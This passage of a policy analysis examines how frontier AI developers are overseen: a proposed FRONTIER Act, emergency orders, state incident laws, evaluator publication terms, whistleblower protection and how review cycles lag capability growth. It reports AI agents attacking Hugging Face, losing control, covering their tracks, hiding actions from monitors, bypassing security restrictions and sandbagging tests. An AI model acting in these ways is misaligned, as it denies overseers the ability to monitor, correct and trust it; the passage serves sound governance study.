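| Developer files its response and the opinion with the government | 31 March | 7 June |
| Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | 31 March | No duty to publish |

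The government would hear about the trick within a week but might not learn what the developer intended to do until 7 June, 28 days after the IVO reached its conclusion. The public could wait much longer because the duty to publish covers only regular reports. The next regular report would be due by 1 September, and the developer would have until 1 October, almost five months after the discovery, to publish it.

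The week also starts only when the IVO "determines" that something has changed, so an IVO that spent April and May deciding whether the trick was serious would not be late. Some discretion is unavoidable, since nobody wants verifiers to report every suspicion, but requiring a short notice whenever an IVO begins a serious investigation would help.

The signed opinion is the best part of this procedure because it means a developer can't simply promise to "strengthen safeguards". The IVO must say in writing whether the promised repair is adequate, and the government receives both documents. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check whether the developer has made the repair.

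The bill does not itself require a developer that receives an unfavourable opinion to carry out the IVO's recommendations. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. A developer that misses a deadline, refuses access or makes a material misrepresentation in its response can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. But until the rules on corrective action exist, a developer that replied on time and did very little could argue that it had obeyed the law.

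### How an emergency order would work

If the IVO concluded on 10 May that the trick posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours, until 13 May, to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The danger would have to be present or impending, and large enough to count as a catastrophe under the bill (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage). Help with a biological weapon could plausibly meet that test.

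The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order might develop like this:

1. On 14 May the Secretary issues a provisional order after making a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, and must explain why in writing.
2. The developer has ten days, until 24 May, to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 23 June. The Secretary, not the developer, has to show that the evidence is adequate.
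3. The provisional order lapses on 28 June, after 45 days. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, with a written finding and the reasons for it.
4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.
5. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

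The order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it. Anyone who broke the order could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Until a provisional order became final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, and the official who conducts the hearing may work for the Secretary. A hostile administration could therefore take a rival's best model off the market for about six weeks on weak evidence. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing any order, which offers some protection, but would have to publish only final orders. It would be better to disclose publicly at least that a provisional order exists. Still, a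 temporary loss of business seems acceptable if it lets the government act before a catastrophe.

The high threshold is a bigger problem. No one has reported that the Hugging Face attack did anywhere near $1 billion in damage. To stop OpenAI's hacking evaluations under this bill, the Secretary would have had to argue that agents capable of the attack might soon do something much worse. An IVO that considered a developer's safeguards poor, but could not say that disaster was imminent, would have no way to trigger an order. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

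Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill on the same day in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days and could pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members arrive in January.

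The bill appeared two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered the attack. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model.

### Incident reports under state law

Developers must also report some incidents themselves, whether or not a monitor has noticed them. The three state laws have similar reporting rules, and the FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern.

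| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Signed; frameworks and audits start in January 2028 | Bill in committee |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce |
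| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Civil penalties, sought by the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

The deadline falls to 24 hours in California and Illinois, and under the bill, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill would also require large developers to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

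The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In California and Illinois, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report few, if any, of the more than 80 losses of control in California's complaint. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so all of them might count. But it doesn't define loss of control, so a developer would have to decide whether an agent that opened one forbidden web page had escaped its control.

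The laws also cover models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks during the summer, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But California excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could dispute both conditions at length. It would be simpler to require a report whenever a model gets into another organisation's systems without permission.

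If a developer sent a report 60 days late, California could fine it at most $1 million for that violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the state's upper tier. The federal penalty under the FRONTIER Act could reach $60 million because it accrues daily.

It is unclear whether the federal rules would replace state rules. The original FRONTIER Act bans new state duties, including those on incident reporting. On 19 November Representative Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would preserve stronger state laws, but she had not released the text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

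### What evaluators may publish

Embedded evaluators have no statutory powers, so their contracts determine what they may publish. The terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI were among the most restrictive. METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The Straits Times reported that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

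The summary still described two alarming flaws. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The other might have let Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether these were the two worst findings in the 61 pages or the two safest to publish.

The same two organisations had more freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI still influenced the result. They had planned to spend two days at the company. According to Reuters, the work took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They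 said that, apart from the redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The evaluators admitted that how they wrote and redacted the report was shaped by a worry that a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They deserve credit for saying so, but their worry shows that a company can soften a report without asking, because evaluators know they need to be invited back.

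In September, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

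Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If that is accurate, OpenAI has improved on the terms of the summer pilot. Anthropic's exception is worrying because new evaluators, who have little reputation to protect them, have a strong incentive to please their first important host.

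### Apollo's right to say what is missing

Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI best shows what a reasonable compromise might look like. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and another on tests, internal use and detection. According to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the reports will include questions that Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

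The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an approved OpenAI employee tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore an alarm. Apollo cannot publish this on the employee's word alone. It must establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitoring logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

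An attentive reader would learn a good deal from a sentence such as "OpenAI declined to confirm how staff respond to alarms." The prospect of such a sentence also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm awkward facts, since a refusal may look worse. But most people will not read the section on limitations, and a company can tolerate many vague sentences of this kind.

### Trade secrets and security against candour

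The companies have good reasons to want some control. Evaluators see unreleased models and training methods worth billions of dollars, and could take what they learn to a rival. Both companies also have to consider attackers, who could use a detailed account of how to hide an agent from OpenAI's monitors.

Evaluators reply that the information developers want to keep secret is often the same information that reveals risks. For example, nobody can judge whether a monitoring system works without knowing what it monitors, which a developer may regard as confidential. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. A company that alone decides what to redact will also be tempted to remove material that is merely embarrassing. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes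 at a cost".

The security argument is strong, but it mostly supports delaying publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give the company about 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. The same practice would suit the flaws that METR and Redwood found, which are much less dangerous to describe once OpenAI has repaired them. A trick that works on every developer's models might have to stay secret for longer.

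Protecting trade secrets is a reason to remove details, but not to stop an evaluator from saying that something is missing. The company also should not have the final say on what counts as a secret. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the Under Secretary. Until a law exists, a developer and its evaluator could name an arbitrator in their contract to decide.

Some of the precautions under discussion in October could do more harm than redactions. One was to have company employees watch the evaluators work, which would make frank conversations with other staff unlikely. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. If this applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer work at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and there are too few good evaluators to replace it easily.

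### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The engineer who told the monitor about the trick also took a risk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its technical contact with METR over the Hugging Face attack, along with two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says he heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but that he got no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

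Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies sharing any. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including the Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also warned that the dismissals had frightened their former colleagues.

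OpenAI gave a different account. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It also said that the decisions had nothing to do with safety concerns and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the statement. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

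Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the three broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull away from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, the dismissals make monitoring harder. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Staff who don't know which conversation broke the rules will avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing the three cases by publishing a clear rule on what employees may tell an evaluator and who can authorise them to say more.

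### Who protects a whistleblower

California's frontier law would be the obvious protection for OpenAI's staff. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

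The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company, such as a superior, but not reports to outside evaluators. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify if he could show that the danger was specific enough, but anything he told METR probably would not. An engineer who hands METR a confidential document could also lack protection, even if METR is on site to look for that kind of evidence.

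Illinois's protections are broader in that they cover contractors and affiliates as well as employees, according to Mondaq. New York's general labour law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Neither law is designed for someone who confides in an embedded evaluator.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, has no whistleblower protection. Anyone could confidentially report a critical incident to the Under Secretary, but the bill would not stop an employer from firing them for it. This is strange because the sponsors' own June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included such protections. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted this. Other bills before Congress would support AI whistleblowers, but the FRONTIER Act should have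 its own protections because it depends on people telling verifiers the truth. The simplest reform would be to add licensed verifiers and embedded evaluators to the list of people whom employees may safely tell. Verifiers and evaluators already have to keep the developer's secrets, so the developer would lose little.

### When a company rejects a finding

Suppose Apollo plants examples of subversive reasoning among OpenAI's transcripts and finds that the company's monitors miss half of them. OpenAI replies that the examples were unrealistic and that it will change nothing.

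OpenAI may be right that Apollo's evidence is wrong, because evaluators make mistakes and may not understand how a system works in practice. The two teams could agree on better examples and repeat the test. If they still disagree, Apollo can publish its conclusion, but OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo discloses, according to UA.News. Readers would then have to decide which of them to believe without seeing all the evidence.

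Under the White House Accord, the finding should also go to a board committee. But the committee can accept management's explanation, and the Accord has no penalty for accepting a bad one.

Publication can still have legal consequences. If OpenAI had told customers that its monitors reliably catch subversion, California or the Federal Trade Commission could cite Apollo's report as evidence of deception. This gives companies reason to take published findings seriously, but also to resist publication.

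An IVO in the same position would have somewhat more power, because the government would receive the IVO's opinion of OpenAI's answer. But OpenAI could probably still refuse to make the repair unless the risk was imminent or the Under Secretary had made repairs compulsory. If repairing such faults were a condition of OpenAI's licence, the government could suspend the licence until OpenAI complied.

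Apollo's last resort is to resign and explain why. The resignation of a respected evaluator would embarrass OpenAI, perhaps enough to change its mind, but Apollo would lose access to the models it was worried about. OpenAI could continue the training run while it looked for another evaluator.

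## When capabilities change faster than the review cycle

If Apollo resigned, OpenAI's training run would continue and the model would keep changing. Change is also a problem for monitors who stay, because their report describes the developer as it was when they collected their evidence. An aircraft usually changes little in the months after it passes inspection, but a frontier developer that passes in January may be using two or three models by June that did not exist when the monitor visited.

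### How much can change between two reviews

If a measure of capability doubles every D months and a monitor reviews the developer every T months, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) between reviews. For example, a measure that doubles every four months grows eightfold between yearly reviews.

Reports also take time to appear. If each one comes out L months after the monitor collected the evidence, that evidence is T + L months old by the time the next report appears T months later. The measure has by then grown by a factor of 2^((T + L)/D). The last two columns below assume a delay of two months, which is roughly what some recent assessments have taken.

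| Time between reviews | Growth between reviews, D = 4 | Growth between reviews, D = 7 | Growth before the next report, D = 4 | Growth before the next report, D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times | 11.3 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The six-monthly minimum in the FRONTIER Act belongs in the middle row, and the yearly audits in Illinois belong in the top one.

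Publishing each review a month sooner reduces the maximum age of the evidence by as much as shortening the interval between reviews by a month, and it usually costs less because it requires no extra reviews. It also reduces the average age by twice as much as the shorter interval does. The average age is L + T/2, where L is the delay before publication and T is the interval between reviews.

The formula also gives the longest acceptable review cycle. Capability will no more than double before the next report if T + L is at most D. With a four-month doubling time and a two-month delay, the monitor would have to begin a new review at least every two months.

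### Where four and seven months come from

Both figures come from METR's work on time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has the model attempt each task six times. It then fits a curve of the model's success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

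METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the horizon would grow about 17-fold between yearly reviews. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

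On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it shows some capabilities still growing exponentially, although models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. METR also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Four months therefore still seems a reasonable figure for tasks whose results a computer can check.

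The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR had measured how long humans take for only five of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler's (2026) blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of 10% in a four-month doubling time would change the eightfold growth in the table to between 6.6 and 10 times, which makes little difference to the argument. But an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon could matter a great deal to a rule that applies once a model reaches, say, 20 hours.

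In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes the more fundamental objection that benchmarks select tidy tasks. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports him. The company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on this work is probably only two or three hours, whereas METR's benchmark readings for the best models had passed 16 hours by May.

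OpenAI's figure for the same tasks in March was 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. A reviewer who visited in March and again in October would therefore have found agents succeeding at least twice as often, even on messy real work.

### Why eight times the horizon is not eight times the risk

The same eightfold increase in a model's time horizon can add almost nothing to the risk or nearly all of it, depending on where the horizon starts. Suppose that breaking into a certain hospital's network would take a skilled hacker 40 hours. A model whose horizon grows from five minutes to 40 minutes is still almost no threat to the hospital. If the horizon grows from five hours to 40 hours, the model goes from rarely succeeding to succeeding about half the time.

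In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Risk also depends on who can use the model, whether it would attempt the attack, and what the developer's monitoring would catch. A developer could reduce its risk even while its models' horizons doubled, for instance by cutting off their internet access. The growth figures show how far out of date the evidence may be, but a monitor has to reassess the developer to find out how the risk has changed.

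### How old the evidence has been

| Assessment | Evidence from | Published | Delay | Growth during the delay, D = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR with four developers | Up to 16 March 2026 | 19 May | 64 days | 1.4 times |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | System as of 21 July 2026 | 22 October | 93 days | 1.7 times |
| METR on the pace of research at Anthropic | Work up to 29 October 2026 | 5 November | 7 days | Hardly any |

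METR found in the spring that internal agents could not make a rogue deployment hard to shut down, but it expected this finding to become considerably less reassuring within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, which would leave at least seven or eight months between the two.

The pilot at OpenAI ended on 11 August, 72 days before the two groups published their summary. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while the groups examined it. The summary published in October therefore described flaws in an older version.

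METR took a week to publish its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Long delays are therefore not inevitable. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers could not check METR's conclusion very well.

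Leading models now arrive faster than most of these reports. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training last year, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and version 6.2 by late November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. METR and Redwood published their summary 93 days after the state of affairs they had examined at OpenAI, and Anthropic probably finished two models in that time.

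Public measurements can lag even further, because they usually begin only when a company releases a model. METR says that a time-horizon measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that it skips some models because its capacity is limited. As of 6 October, METR's tracker had no logged updates since 8 May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026).

Laws take even longer to have an effect. Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, almost 18 months before the first audits can begin. At the rate cited earlier of one major model every 110 days, about five will be released in that time. A capability measure that doubles every four months would grow about 22-fold, and one that doubles every seven months would grow nearly sixfold.

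### Old findings, outgrown tests and obsolete standards

A review can fail in three ways as models improve, and each needs a different repair.

A monitor's finding can be right when it is made but later stop being true. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before by October.

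METR's figure is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic might still have been below the line in October or already above it in August. Some of the difference also comes from METR's use of data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold. In any case, nobody should have kept relying on the August finding until the following summer.

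A test that has become too easy for a model still gives a score, but the score no longer measures the model's capability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt in September to measure Astra's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can do, without writing out its reasoning. This matters because monitors who read a model's reasoning to catch misconduct cannot see reasoning it doesn't write down. Astra solved nearly everything in the test suite, so the researchers could say only that its horizon was between eight minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. In an earlier paper that used data up to April, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

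Researchers can see when a model has reached the top score on a test. But a model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform, which O'Brien calls sandbagging in *Evaluation Awareness*. Researchers may then see only a reassuringly low score, and running the test monthly instead of yearly would produce more misleading results.

An audit against an obsolete standard checks the wrong thing, even if its finding is recent and its tests are good. An auditor could have correctly reported in June 2026 that OpenAI was complying with its Frontier Governance Framework without examining the models that attacked Hugging Face a month later, because the framework mostly covers released models. The framework was arguably too narrow from the start, since developers already made heavy use of unreleased models.

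Legal standards can be especially slow to change. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds for computing power and money at least every two years, and a change would take effect no earlier than 180 days after publication. Anything that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. The bill does better on minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which the Under Secretary would review every year and could update at any time.

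Writing a standard as a general principle can make it last longer. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators begin mostly with principles, oversee compliance closely, and adopt more specific rules as the science matures. A principle that developers must keep their agents under control wherever they run them would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, while a rule about testing models before release would not. But principles are harder to enforce because someone has to judge whether the developer did enough, and regulators don't yet have many people who can do this. Schuett and colleagues accept this drawback and call for governments to build up expertise urgently.

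### Silicon Valley Bank outgrew its supervisors

Bank supervisors can fall behind even with legal powers, permanent staff and well-established measures of risk. The parent company of Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. Its doubling time was about 15 months, much longer than those in the table. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision the following month.

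The Federal Reserve applies stricter supervision to banks with more than about $100 billion in assets. It moved Silicon Valley Bank to its large-bank team in February 2021 but took 18 months, until August 2022, to issue the bank's first rating under the stricter system. It rated the bank's governance deficient. The bank would not have faced the Federal Reserve's full stress test until 2024.

Supervisors had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. Supervisors were planning to downgrade its rating for interest rate risk, but it failed before they finished. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day.

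The calculation above therefore omits repair time. If a company takes R months to repair a fault after the report, the fault can last T + L + R months, and more frequent reviews do not shorten R.

Besides rapid growth, the Federal Reserve's review blamed the bank's managers, weaker rules adopted in 2019, and a culture in which supervisors felt they needed more evidence before acting. Michael Barr, who led the review, had taken charge of supervision only in July 2022, so most of this criticism fell on his predecessors. But the Government Accountability Office also concluded that supervisors had been too slow to escalate. A monitor who found 31 faults at a frontier developer would need the authority to make the developer fix them before moving on to its next model.

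### How often Anthropic tests its own models

Anthropic has changed its policy on how often to test models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) increased fourfold, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. As a safety margin, the tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still about six times below the dangerous level, so that the model would not become dangerous before the next test.

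Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept a fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for testing, but changed the other trigger from three months to six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic explained that frequent testing had left less time for thorough testing. Version 2 also replaced the fixed safety margin with an informal forecast of how much results might improve before the next round of testing. Version 3, released in February 2026, put more emphasis on reports about risk across the whole company, which Anthropic said it would publish every three to six months.

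If the doubling time is seven months, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six raises the growth between tests from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 1.8. If it is four months, growth rises from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.8. Anthropic lengthened its interval just as models had begun to improve faster, according to METR's later estimate.

The company's reason was still good, since one careful test every six months is probably more useful than two hurried ones. The loss of the fixed margin seems more serious. A developer that tests less often needs a larger margin, and an informal forecast can easily be too optimistic. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team did not expect to find such a large acceleration at Anthropic.

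### Reviews triggered by events

Instead of waiting for a date, a monitor could begin a new review when something important changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests three kinds of trigger:

- A model exceeds the previous best score on general capability benchmarks, during training or after deployment.
- The developer changes the system significantly, for example by adding web search, a longer context window or a way for customers to fine-tune it.
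- Outsiders make an advance that lets users get more out of the model, such as better software for running it as an agent.

Triggers like these start reviews at the right time. A review of the untested coding assistant in the earlier example would have started when it received internet access, not at the end of the year. But somebody has to detect the trigger, and the developer, who will usually know first, will also usually be the party that least wants a review.

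A trigger based on computing power is the easiest to check, since a developer can count the operations in a training run. But METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so this trigger could miss the change monitors most need to notice. A trigger based on effective compute would help, but outsiders can't easily measure it. A capability trigger requires a test that is still hard enough to show when models improve.

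Incident triggers rely on evidence that is hard to dispute, but they fire only after something has gone wrong. They could also overwhelm the monitor if every incident led to a full review, since OpenAI alone reported 80 or more losses of control to California. A short inquiry into each incident, with a full review only for serious or repeated ones, would be more practical. Calendar reviews should continue in case a trigger doesn't fire when it should.

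### Continuous access and quarterly summaries

A monitor with continuous access doesn't need to wait for a review date or a trigger. METR's six employees at Anthropic can in principle notice a new model in the week staff begin to use it. But the access remains at the company's discretion, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stresses.

Even with guaranteed access, a monitor would need time to reach conclusions. METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, conducted about 15 interviews and received a great deal of internal data. It still had little confidence in its view that nothing would hold back progress over the next 12 months, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Continuous access is most useful for noticing that something has changed, and the monitor should be able to report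 the change before working out what it means.

The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use would take little effort to produce and would cover the models that public testing misses. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow only 1.7-fold between summaries.

The company would write these summaries itself, however, and might not understand its own situation. OpenAI's staff had not understood the messages between its agents, so a summary at the end of June 2026 would probably have contained nothing alarming. The next one would have arrived more than two months after the attack. A developer could also agree on a different schedule with the Under Secretary.

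It would be better to require plain facts alongside the company's opinion. These could include a dated list of the models in internal use, what each may access, how many alarms the monitoring system raised, and how many of those nobody has investigated. An official could then see that a new model had appeared, or that the backlog of uninvestigated alarms had tripled, without relying on the company's assessment of the risk.

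### Using AI to monitor AI

AI monitors can read millions of transcripts, work at night and improve as the models they watch improve. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Those tasks mostly involve watching for technical problems, not deception, but the result suggests that agents could take over much routine checking.

AI models are much worse at deciding what to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. When models outgrow the existing evaluations, monitors need new ones more than anything else. Until models get better at designing them, AI assistance will speed up existing tests more than the development of new ones.

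More worryingly, the monitor model may share the faults of the model it monitors. If both come from the same developer and similar training, they may overlook the same misconduct, or the monitor may conceal the other's misconduct. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to reveal its secrets to a competitor's system. Human monitors should also plant examples of misconduct regularly to see what the AI monitor misses.

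### Approvals that expire

A regulator could make each approval expire on a set date unless the developer shows that its evidence is still good. The developer would then lose by delaying, as with Crown's casino licence. If D, the time capability takes to double, is four months and the reviewer takes one month to report, an approval would have to expire after three months to keep capability from more than doubling while the developer relies on old evidence.

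Under current proposals, approvals would last much longer or have no end date. Charters would last ten years under Representative Jayapal's framework. At a four-month doubling time, that is 30 doublings, or a more than billionfold increase. That is too far to extrapolate, but a ten-year charter is clearly no assurance about a company's current models. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency restrictions expire, but a developer can continue if a verifier's report is late.

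Regulators may not dare to let short-term approvals lapse. If hospitals and banks depend on a model, switching it off because a reviewer is two weeks late could do more harm than leaving it on. Regulators would probably grant extensions automatically, and developers would learn to expect them.

Giving approvals for different activities different end dates would help. An unchanged model becomes riskier only gradually, mostly as users find new ways to use it, so approval to keep selling it could last a year. Permission to train a more capable model, or to give internal agents new powers, could expire after three or four months. If that shorter review was late, customers would keep the model they had, and only the developer's next step would wait.

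### Slowing development to the pace of review

All the remedies so far try to shorten T + L. The alternative is to lengthen D. With yearly reviews and a two-month reporting delay, D would have to be at least 14 months to keep capability from more than doubling. Models would have to improve about 3.5 times more slowly than with a four-month doubling time.

Amodei called in September for frontier developers to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. METR's November findings suggest that Amodei's call had not yet slowed Anthropic itself. However, most of the progress METR measured came before September, and Amodei had not promised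 that Anthropic would slow down alone.

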